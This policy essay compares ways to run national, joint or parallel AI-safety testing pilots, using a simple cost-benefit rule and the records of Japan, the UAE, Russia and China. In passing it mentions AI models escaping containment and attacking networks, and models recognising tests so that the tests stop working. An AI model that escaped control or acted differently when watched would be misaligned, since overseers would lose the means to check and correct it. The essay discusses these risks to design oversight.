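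A government that only reads a pilot's reports misses some of what participants learn. A participant can ask the institute to repeat a test with different settings, and its engineers learn where the procedure tends to go wrong. Reports usually leave out the failed attempts that would save the next country six months. The host's register also includes incidents at Japanese companies only if those companies file them. These advantages of joining are largest for a government with the engineers to use them.

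### Legal barriers and rivals' gains

Sometimes a ministry wants to join but the law forbids it. If the host is the United States, its engineers may need a licence before they show certain technology to Chinese colleagues, because American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Sanctions may stop a Russian institute from receiving equipment or payment for its work. The invited country can also have its own restrictions, for example on sending company data abroad.

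These laws also discourage activities they don't prohibit. A university lawyer who is unsure whether a workshop is lawful will often advise staff to stay away, since the university gains little by attending and could pay a large fine. The host should therefore get written permission for specific activities before it invites anyone from a sanctioned country. It can also limit the work to published material, which American export controls generally exempt. This would allow joint work on public tests and public models, but not on the test of unreleased models, however good the pilot is.

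A government may also refuse a benefit because a rival would benefit more. Suppose Chinese engineers would learn a little about containing models from a joint test, while American engineers would learn a lot. The Chinese government may still object if it expects the difference to matter in a later military or commercial contest. International relations scholars call this a concern about relative gains.

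Competition for power can also make governments reluctant to restrain their own companies. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's argument that the United States preferred to privatise and exploit the internet rather than regulate it with other states. Reis argues that governments have a similar incentive to remove constraints that might limit the national power they could gain from AI. The internet is only one case, and the paper is mainly about AI workers, so it doesn't show how often such incentives decide whether a government joins a pilot. But they could plausibly lead the United States or China to turn down a trial that would make both safer.

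The best reply is that each side also gains from the other's safety. If a test leads a Chinese developer to fix a model that could have escaped and attacked foreign networks, Americans are safer too, whichever team learned more. This argument is strongest for knowledge that prevents accidents and is hard to turn into an advantage. It is weak for a test that shows step by step how a model broke into a hospital's network, because the same steps would help an attacker. A rival's objection may therefore apply to only some parts of the pilot, and the host should ask which ones before it accepts a refusal as final.

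### A simple decision rule

Most of these reasons can be put into one comparison. A government should join if

wL + M + V − X − D > uL

Here L is the value of the pilot's findings to that government. The weight w is how much of this value it can use if it joins, and u is how much it can use if it only reads the results. M stands for material benefits, such as computing power or training, and V for influence over the rules. X is the exposure cost and D the status cost. The left side is the value of joining, and the right side is the value of staying out and reading the report.

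Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invited government values the findings at 10. It could use 80 percent of that value as a participant (w = 0.8) and 40 percent as a reader (u = 0.4). The host offers modest training worth 1 and no influence over the rules. Exposure and status each subtract 3. Joining is then worth 8 + 1 + 0 − 3 − 3 = 3, and reading is worth 4. The government stays out, even though it thinks the findings are valuable and would learn twice as much by joining.

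The table changes this example in four ways and leaves the other numbers as they were.

| Change to the example | Joining | Reading | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | Stay out |
| Findings worth 15 | 7 | 6 | Join |
| More training and computing power, M = 3 | 5 | 4 | Join |
| Fuller published reports, u = 0.6 | 3 | 6 | Stay out |
| Observing only, w = 0.5, M = 0, X = 0, D = 2 | 3 | 4 | Stay out |

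By joining, a government gains (w − u)L more learning than it would get from reading the reports. In the original example this is 4, and the training brings the total benefit to 5, against costs of 6. Better findings help the host recruit only if participants can use more of them than readers can. Fuller reports make joining less attractive because they let readers use more of the findings.

The rule omits legal bans, which prevent a government from joining whatever the values of the terms. It also omits fear of a rival's gain, which would have to be subtracted from the left side as another term. And it models a government as a single decision-maker. In practice, the science ministry may care about L, the security service about X and the foreign ministry about D, and any of them may be able to block the decision. No one can measure these quantities precisely. A host that has just been refused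 can still use the rule to consider which term was too large or too small before spending more money on the findings.

In a national pilot, V is close to zero by design. The host can consult the other governments and sometimes take their advice, but giving them a binding say would make the pilot international.

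## The case for international pilots, and how many countries to start with

In an international pilot, governments share control, so V is no longer close to zero. If Japan helped the host draft the protocol, it could ask for tests in Japanese and for a record of how many weeks testing adds to a launch in Tokyo. Its minister would also find it easier to defend at home a programme that Japan had helped design than one designed by someone else. Japan would lose less status by joining, but probably still some, especially if one country supplied most of the engineers and money.

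Joint ownership should also produce better evidence, because the same scheme runs under several legal systems at once. If four countries run the same register and developers report promptly only in the two that impose heavy fines, the governments learn that prompt reporting depends on heavy fines. The countries that volunteer may still be unusual, as the test sites in China's policy experiments were, but they are less likely to all be unusual in the same way.

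Developers may also accept joint rules more readily. Mengesha argues that costly safety measures meet resistance unless the rules seem fair and technically justified and bind competitors equally. A Japanese developer that has to wait six weeks has less reason to object if its foreign rivals have to wait too.

Governments can also support joint work without owning it, as they do with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to nominate advisers. It also means no government has to stand behind the findings, whereas the owners of a pilot would.

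### Three versions and their supporters

A host that wants co-owners must decide which governments to approach first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom claimed in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that large organisations cooperate more deeply if they begin with few members. For AI, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries for a project far more ambitious than a pilot.

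Gilligan (2004) argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that reluctant members need not weaken cooperation among committed ones, which supports including rivals from the start. He was writing about problems such as pollution, so his argument doesn't deal with military secrets.

In *Fixing the Climate*, Sabel and Victor recommend that many places experiment with climate policy and then review the results together. Parallel pilots come closest to this approach. In a brief on the Paris Agreement, they called for mechanisms to assess which national policies work, and saw a pivotal role for the United States, China and the European Union. Those three are not all close allies, but they can compare climate policies without revealing secrets to one another.

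### The decision rule with shared ownership

The invented government from the earlier example values the findings at 10. It stayed out of the national pilot because joining was worth 8 + 1 + 0 − 3 − 3 = 3, while reading the findings without joining was worth 4.

Suppose joint ownership gives this government influence worth 2 and cuts its status cost to 1. Joining is now worth 8 + 1 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 7, while reading is worth 4, so the government joins. Either change alone would have been enough, since it would have raised the value of joining to 5.

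Suppose the invited government is a rival with an exposure cost of 8, because the pilot would show the host's intelligence services exactly what they most want to see. Joining is worth 8 + 1 + 2 − 8 − 1 = 2, and the rival stays out. To persuade it to join with influence alone, the host would have to raise V from 2 to more than 4.

With parallel pilots, the rival tests its models at home and shares only results, so its exposure cost falls to 3. It also learns less because it can't watch the other institutes at work, which lowers w from 0.8 to 0.7. Joining is then worth 7 + 1 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 6, so the rival takes part.

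| Version | Joining | Reading | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| National pilot | 3 | 4 | Stay out |
| Joint ownership, V = 2, D = 1 | 7 | 4 | Join |
| Joint ownership, rival with X = 8 | 2 | 4 | Stay out |
| Parallel pilots, same rival, X = 3, w = 0.7 | 6 | 4 | Join |
| Parallel pilots, but X = 5 | 4 | 4 | Stay out |
| Parallel pilots, but D = 3 | 4 | 4 | Stay out |

Joint ownership therefore helps with governments that object to having no say or to following another country's lead. It does little for a government that fears exposure, and nothing for one whose laws forbid it to take part. Parallel pilots help with exposure, but only if the participants can compare results without opening up their work. In the last two rows, the rival gains nothing by joining, either because explaining a mismatch in scores raises its exposure cost to 5 or because it still feels that it is following the host.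 Since either change is enough to alter the result, the example can't predict what Russia or China would do.

A weaker test may hardly affect who joins. Suppose bargaining over the protocol halves the value of the findings from 10 to 5. For the friendly government, joining is then worth 4 + 1 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 3 and reading is worth 2, so it still joins. A host could therefore recruit many partners for a pilot whose findings are worth half as much, so the number of members is a poor measure of success.

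### Depth and breadth

The more governments own a pilot, the more of them have to agree on the test. Suppose three governments want developers to allow eight, six and two weeks respectively for testing before they release a model. If they need one common period and none will accept more than it prefers, they will settle on two weeks. If the first two start without the third, they can agree on six. The total number of weeks across all three countries is a crude measure of depth. The three-country pilot scores 6, and the two-country pilot scores 12 even if the third country does no testing.

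This is the trade-off behind the advice to start small. In the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, members vote on a common policy. Gilligan illustrates it with eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they adopt the sixth state's preferred policy. If only the first five join, they adopt the third state's, which is stricter. The founders can admit the others later, as those states become willing to accept the stricter policy. In the pilot, the third government might watch for a year, see that six weeks did little harm to its partners' developers, and join on those terms, which would bring the score to 18.

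Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from requiring everyone to adopt the same policy. If each government can set its own period, the three can test for eight, six and two weeks, which scores 16. The first two would gain nothing by testing less, and doing so wouldn't make the agreement more attractive to the third, which wants a short period for its own developers and is happy for others to test longer.

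He supports this with a bargaining model in which one state proposes different limits for each of the others. In his example, five countries pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. If all five sign, total pollution falls from 6 to about 2.2. If the first four exclude the fifth, it falls only to about 3.5. Three of those four also cut their pollution less than they would in the larger treaty, because they get nothing from the fifth country.

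The fifth country, however, would be better off outside the four-country treaty because it would get cleaner water without cutting anything. Gilligan removes this incentive to stay out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. He acknowledges this limitation, which is a large one for the imagined host because the host can't stop Russia from declining the invitation and still reading the report.

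He also accepts that some agreements need a single policy. Countries that share a currency share one money supply, and European governments discussed letting a hard core adopt the euro first. An AI pilot involves some decisions that countries must make together and others that they can make separately. The test settings have to match, or the scores mean different things, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes discovered in 2024. The waiting period and the penalty for failing can differ. For the register, countries need a common definition of a serious incident but could set different deadlines for reporting one. This suggests letting a few capable institutes settle the test settings and then allowing a larger group to choose how strictly to apply the test.

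Separate terms for each country require much more negotiation, though. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that this has to be weighed against the waste in offering every state the same deal, which gives some states more than they needed to comply. The host can manage separate terms for four invited governments, but with forty it would probably need two or three standard packages.

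Other research suggests that the trade-off between depth and participation is less general. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the usual claim is too simple because depth has several dimensions. For example, a pilot might have a demanding test but no duty to act on the result. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group of states first negotiates a trade deal but not in follow-up agreements. If AI pilots are similar, starting small matters most in the first round.

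### Why countries stay in

Even governments that agree on a test may prefer to let others run it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) notes that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so each member must have its own reasons to stay. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks how many countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. He assumes that all countries are alike and that members can't exclude anyone from the benefits.

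To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose ten countries could each test frontier models. Testing costs a country 2.5 and, by making everyone safer, gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. If three countries test, each gains 3 at a cost of 2.5, so it comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay. A fourth country would come out 1.5 ahead by joining but 3 ahead by staying out, because the other three would continue without it. So three countries test and the other seven benefit without testing, although every country would come out 7.5 ahead if all ten tested.

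If testing costs 9.5 instead, nobody gains unless all ten take part. If one leaves, the rest stop testing, so all ten have a reason to stay, but each gains only 0.5. This illustrates Barrett's main result, that a self-enforcing agreement can hold nearly every country only when the total gain from cooperating is small. He also found that the main difficulty is deterring countries from staying out, and that a treaty that does this can usually enforce compliance too.

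The model fits some benefits of the imagined pilot better than others. When a developer repairs a dangerous AI model, people in every country are safer. The partners can't limit that benefit to members, but they can reserve the test software and early warnings for them. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went further and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett considers this a crucial difference from the Kyoto climate treaty, which had no such deterrent. Trade sanctions would be out of proportion for a two-year trial. A host should choose a few partners whose departure would end the pilot, and make sure it is worth running even if all other countries only read the results.

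### Experiments under uncertainty

The countries in Barrett's model know the costs and benefits of cooperation, but governments that are considering testing frontier models know neither. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, Sabel and Victor propose experimentalist governance for problems of this kind. A group of willing founders agrees on a broad goal and a first step. Firms and local regulators try out solutions, others with relevant experience review the results, and the members then revise their goals as well as their methods. The group stays open to newcomers with something to contribute.

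The Montreal Protocol is again the main example. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the most common ozone-depleting chemicals by 1998, without agreeing on the size of the risk or on whether half was the right figure. Committees of regulators, academics and industry experts then looked for substitutes, one type of use at a time. Promising pilot projects led to larger trials before a committee judged a substitute ready for general use. For asthma inhalers, one of the harder uses, the committee consulted doctors and manufacturers country by country, and the ban followed once firms had developed safe alternatives.

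The invited governments could start with an equally thin agreement, that nobody should release a model that can break out of its containment and that each government will spend a year trying out its own test for this. The Japanese institute might watch what a model does when someone leaves a password within its reach, while the Chinese institute might give a model a simulated network to escape from. At the end of the year, they would run the more informative test in every country, so no government would have to accept another's method before seeing it work.

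Joint review is essential to this approach. Sabel and Victor warn in the Boston Review essay that bottom-up efforts without direction or discipline lead only to churning and inaction. Parallel pilots therefore need more than a meeting at the end, and the first thing they need is a shared vocabulary. Mengesha describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents let countries interpret one another's reports quickly, without renegotiating definitions during a crisis. The imagined register would need similar categories, and writing them would be a useful first task even for governments that share nothing else.

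Montreal had advantages that an AI pilot would lack. Governments could check whether a factory still used a banned chemical, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure a dangerous capability. DuPont, the most prominent manufacturer, broke with the rest of the industry and demanded a phase-out, partly because its substitutes might prove more profitable. Firms that lagged behind faced exclusion from the market. Sabel and Victor include this kind of threat, which they call a "penalty default", in their design to make obstruction the riskiest choice. A voluntary pilot has no such penalty unless the government of a large market promises to act on the results, so it would probably reproduce the learning in their scheme but not the pressure.

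### What coordination costs

Before any institute in a joint pilot runs a test, the partners have to agree on funding, secrecy and what happens if one of them leaves. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If governments had spent that year negotiating a test, they would have started with one designed for much weaker systems.

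Jointly owned rules are slow to correct, which matters most for the test. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a good test can stop working halfway through a pilot. If each of four governments can veto a new version, a government that expects its own developer to fail that version has a reason to block it. Sabel and Victor blame consensus rules for more than a decade of paralysis at the World Trade Organization. The partners could let a technical committee update the test by majority vote and keep vetoes for the release of sensitive information. But a government worried about exposure may insist on a veto over the test as well.

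A reluctant partner can also weaken the test before the pilot begins. A government with a large hacking programme might agree to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons but refuse to test how well it breaks into networks. The partners may then run only the tests they all accept, and set a pass mark that no institute would have chosen on technical grounds. A developer whose model passes can still advertise the approval of four governments. That could leave the public worse informed than one strict national test would.

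A joint pilot may also reduce national experimentation. An institute with ten evaluators that assigns six to the pilot has four left to try anything else. If every country runs the same test, they will all miss the same faults. The agreement should therefore let members add their own tests and impose stricter rules at home. The partners lose little by this, because extra national tests don't make the common results less comparable.

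Each additional partner also brings more people who could leak a test or a model. Forethought lists weaker information security and more bureaucracy among the disadvantages of an international project compared with a purely American one. A host may have little reason to accept these disadvantages if it has a capable institute, can reach the developers it cares about and mainly wants to learn whether its test works. Joint ownership is more useful to a host that needs foreign incident reports or wants other countries to accept its results.

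### How Forethought chooses founders

Forethought, a research organisation, offers the most detailed plan for choosing the founders of an international AI project. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

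Five of the plan's nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information and so face less risk in exposing such information to one another. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry and could put pressure on Washington by withholding them. Forethought suggests that some of the smaller democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to strengthen their position.

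Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later. China isn't a founder because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse, though the project would encourage China to become a member. Of the four governments the imagined host invites, Japan would help write the rules, the UAE could buy a share, and China could join on terms it hadn't negotiated. The plan mentions Russia only as a country that might be cut off from chip supplies.

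Votes are proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to decide most questions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, and the remaining 33 percent would go to later investors and to countries in good standing. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If only the founders hold votes at the start, the United States has 52 of 67, or 78 percent, and meets the first condition by itself, but it would still need the agreement of five other founders to meet the second. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains only the vote threshold, so Japan could have almost no influence despite being a founder.

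The plan is also meant to discourage free-riding. Countries that refrain from attacking members and from training very large models without permission would get access to the project's AI and a share of its profits. Others would lose all AI-related trade. Barrett found the same kind of deterrent in the Montreal Protocol, though the stakes there were much lower.

Forethought presents all this as tentative, and the note's author has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The note's choice of founders also reflects the project's purpose. A project that builds the world's most powerful AI has to keep its models from being stolen, which favours close allies. A pilot that tests public models or compares incident reports has much less to protect, so it could include a more varied group of countries.

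### When a small group becomes a bloc

A group that starts small may never admit more countries. Its founders write the protocol around their own laws, languages and developers, and come to value membership as a sign of alliance. Governments outside the group then build a rival scheme. Two years later there are two tests whose results nobody can compare, and each side can dismiss the other's findings as political. A plan like Forethought's, which would cut some outsiders off from trade, makes this more likely. Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

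Supporters of a small start can point to groups that grew. The Montreal Protocol focused at first on industrialised countries, and developing countries joined after the members gave them longer deadlines and a fund that paid essentially all their costs. A theoretical study, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, also finds that a coalition can become large over time even if it starts small. Waiting for rivals is also risky, since negotiations with them may fail and leave the world with no shared test. The founders can reduce the danger of a bloc by publishing technical entry conditions on the first day and giving each new member a vote on the next version of their protocol.

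These measures may be enough to bring in a friendly latecomer. Suppose the founders have already made most of the choices, so V is only 0.5, and a country that joins late loses 2 in status. With the other original numbers, joining is worth 8 + 1 + 0.5 − 3 − 2 = 4.5 to a friendly country, slightly more than reading. But a rival that runs the finished protocol in parallel gets only 7 + 1 + 0.5 − 3 − 2 = 3.5, so it stays out, although it would have joined as a co-author. A host that wants rivals to use its test later should therefore involve them in writing the common protocol, even if it runs the sensitive tests only with governments it trusts.

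## What Japan, the UAE, Russia and China have joined and refused

The four invited governments have made several real choices since 2021 about what to join, and these are better evidence than invented numbers of whether Russia or China would help a host write its protocol. They may also help show whether governments stay out of a scheme because of their political system, their alliances, their need for chips and investment, or the identity of the host.

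The table covers eight schemes. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a British summit that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The Hiroshima Process produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers under Japan's G7 presidency, and countries that endorse them make up its Friends Group. The network of AI safety institutes ran the joint tests described earlier. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supplies that AI depends on, and some of its members also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

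| Scheme | Japan | UAE | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Joined | Joined | Absent, apparently not invited | Joined |
| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | Founder | Appears to have joined | Outside | Outside |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joined | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| UNESCO recommendation | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Accepted by consensus | Accepted by consensus | Accepted by consensus | Accepted by consensus |
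| WAICO | Outside, though China welcomes new members | Probably outside, though China welcomes new members | Founding signatory | Founder and host |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Joined in 2026 | Outside | Outside |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Signed | Outside | Outside |

"Outside" means only that the country has not joined. It may have declined an invitation or never received one, and governments seldom disclose which. The entries for the United Nations describe a weaker commitment than a signature. According to *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the General Assembly adopted the terms of reference for the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, so none of the four countries insisted on a vote.

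The table contains no refusal announced by a government. Japan's absence from WAICO comes closest to a refusal, because China has said publicly that more countries are welcome. Russia was probably absent from Bletchley because of a British decision, made in the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so its absence is weak evidence of what Russia would have signed.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

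Officials from the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025 (VOA, 2026). The State Department said it wanted to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and did not intend to isolate anyone. By June 2026, membership had grown to include Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

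That month, 35 countries also signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory could still join the imagined pilot, but it might struggle to explain to Washington why developers must wait several weeks before each release.

Far fewer countries signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories want to protect sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge used to make it, and the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains rely on. VOA reports that they plan to work together against theft and smuggling.

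The State Department text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience and one on policies that favour innovation. None of the groups is a governance pilot, but the security group could later run one, for example to test whether customs officers can detect smuggled chips.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. The ministry named only some of the signatories. The fullest list is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by Supercar Blondie, a website best known for cars. It includes ten African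 and twelve Asian founders, the same totals given in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That makes 37, one fewer than the 38 that China counts. The UAE is not among the 37, so it has probably not signed, although it could be the missing signatory.

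The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no G7 country or EU member was among the first 29 signatories. None was among the next eight either, although Serbia and Georgia, both EU candidates, signed. WAICO is strong in Southeast Asia, where Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam have signed. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica instead.

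Some countries have joined schemes on both sides. Kazakhstan and Kenya both helped found WAICO. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, and Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, alongside the United States and Britain. But none of the ten San Francisco signatories is among WAICO's 37 known signatories. Governments may find it easy to belong to both groups while members have few obligations, and harder once one group starts deciding which technologies to keep from outsiders. Ten signatories are too few to be sure of this.

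### Japan

Japan prefers guidance to penalties at home. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but contains no fines. Japan has had an AI safety institute since 2024, so it could run the imagined host's test without building a new organisation. Committing to block a model that failed would be harder, because Japan would first need a law that allowed this.

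Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents AI as a source of national power and says competition between countries is intensifying. It wants to work with "like-minded countries" and the Global South on safe AI, and to help Japanese AI companies expand abroad. Japan's cooperation with France covers AI safety and security, and training in other countries. Its programmes for Southeast Asia and Africa focus more on developing AI locally and training people. Japan seems willing to cooperate with many countries, but on different subjects depending on how much it trusts them.

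This approach brings Japan into regular contact with WAICO's members. In March 2026, the ministry invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam to Japan. By the end of July, five of the seven had signed the WAICO agreement. If Japan refused to work with countries that join Chinese schemes, it would rule out many of the partners it is trying to win.

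Japan has also supported a Chinese-led proposal on AI. In 2024, Japan and China co-sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on the subject. The United States led the drafting of one, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the drafting of the other, on helping countries build AI capacity. A pilot might expose Japanese models and put a Chinese official in charge of a Japanese institute, whereas co-sponsoring a resolution did neither.

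Japan's worries about a foreign pilot are probably practical. A strict common rule could delay Japanese developers, and a test shared with China could reveal what Japan's institute can detect. Joining a Chinese-led organisation could also strain Japan's alliance with the United States, which is central to its defence.

In November 2026, after the online meeting that produced the Paris call on AI safety, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took a position that would address the first worry. Libnanews (2026) reports that she supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks and cited the expertise of Japan's institute. But she stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

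Takaichi's position would suit parallel pilots well. Japan could run the host's test in Tokyo, compare scores and discuss what went wrong, while deciding for itself whether a developer must delay a release. Asking Japan to accept a foreign verdict or adopt the same waiting period would be a much bigger request. Japan might eventually agree to this, but her remarks give the host no reason to expect it at the start.

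### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has tried to become an AI power by building institutions early and attracting foreign technology. It appointed an AI minister in 2017 and announced a specialised AI university in 2019, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). It also has experience with pilots. Since 2019, its RegLab scheme has let the government issue temporary licences for technologies that existing laws don't cover, so companies can try a product while officials decide on a permanent rule. RegLab would suit a trial of the incident register, which the UAE's current AI rules lack.

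The UAE's largest AI project depends on the United States. During Donald Trump's visit in 2025, the two countries announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE joined Pax Silica in early 2026, and in April it held the first meeting of a working group with the United States on accelerating AI. The United States has also relaxed its restrictions on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

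The UAE also joined BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China, in 2024, and has so far been able to buy American chips while a member. Membership doesn't require it to show Chinese engineers its data centres, but a joint test of frontier models might bring them much closer to American technology. The National describes growing concern in the United States that adversaries could obtain that technology. The San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE has now signed, treats illicit transfers of it as a threat to all the signatories.

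The UAE therefore has to consider how a third country would respond, which the earlier decision rule leaves out. The rule can account for this by subtracting T, the value of what a third country would take away if a government joined, from the value of joining. In the earlier example of a jointly owned pilot, joining was worth 7 and reading the results was worth 4. If the United States responds to China's participation by delaying chips worth 4 to the UAE, joining is worth only 3, less than the 4 from reading the results, so the UAE stays out even though the test itself hasn't changed.

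The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a host that wants China and the UAE in the same pilot should ask the US government in advance which activities would put chip licences at risk. A written answer might do more to bring in the UAE than better findings or a larger training budget. Without one, the UAE's safest choice would be to test public models at home and keep its American hardware out of the exercise.

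This may also explain why the UAE seems to have stayed out of WAICO, though the Emirati government has not given a reason. Iran's membership is a less likely explanation, since both countries already belong to BRICS. The UAE may simply see little benefit in an organisation that focuses on helping countries with less AI capacity than its own.

### Russia

Russia has no general objection to governance pilots. A 2020 federal law began a five-year experiment in Moscow that relaxed some rules on anonymised personal data for AI developers, and another law that year allowed similar trials elsewhere. These pilots aimed to speed up the use of AI, not to look for dangerous capabilities before release, so they provide little evidence about how Russia would run the imagined host's test. A general AI law also took effect in Russia on 1 September 2026, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем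 Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

Russia's 2019 national AI strategy includes technological sovereignty among its principles, which means having enough domestic AI capacity to avoid depending on other countries and generally preferring Russian technology. Letting a foreign institute decide whether a Russian model was safe would challenge that principle even if the model passed every test. Russian officials would probably also expect a Western host to share what it learned with its intelligence services.

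Sanctions reduce both what Russia can gain from a Western pilot and what it can lose by joining a Chinese scheme. The United States, the European Union and Japan have restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022. A Western host can't easily offer computing power to a Russian institute, so M in the decision rule is small. The United States can't punish Russia for joining WAICO by withholding chips that it already refuses to sell, so T is small too.

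Other sanctioned countries have said openly what they want from WAICO. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian foreign ministry official at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, called for affordable and non-discriminatory access to AI models and computing power, and criticised unilateral coercive measures. Russia probably has similar hopes. But signing the agreement doesn't oblige China to supply chips, and China has too few advanced ones to supply them freely.

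In November 2026, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a resolution accepting the WAICO agreement, which Russia had already signed. The foreign ministry must now notify China. Kazakov (2026) adds in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova described AI as a further area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Klerk.ru reports that Russia also promotes its approach to AI governance through the UN Global Dialogue, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and ASEAN.

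Concern for sovereignty did not stop Russia from joining WAICO, which China proposed and hosts. Perhaps Russia objects mainly to Western leadership, or perhaps WAICO asks for nothing that threatens Russian sovereignty. Moving the pilot to a UN body could help if Russia cares mostly about who leads, but if it cares mostly about what it must reveal, it would refuse to submit an unreleased model to a UN laboratory too. Russia's record so far fits both explanations, because no international body has asked it for such a model.

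### China

China already reviews some AI services before the public can use them. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the government. The review covers politically forbidden content as well as safety, so its purpose differs from that of the imagined host's test. Still, Chinese developers are used to showing their work to officials, though not to officials from another country, as they would in the pilot.

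Beijing wants other countries to see it as a founder of AI governance rather than a country that joined Western schemes late. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China's decision to ratify the WAICO agreement before anyone else was evidence of sincerity, and that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China may also gain customers, because ministries that learn to use AI through Chinese training and models may later buy more of both.

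China has also invited its rivals to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China also invited the European Commission, according to a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, relayed in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The Commission had already joined Pax Silica on behalf of the EU.

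The day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive groups. In July, Xi Jinping had warned against "overstretching the national security concept". China has an obvious interest in this argument, since the United States cites national security to justify export controls that limit the chips China can buy.

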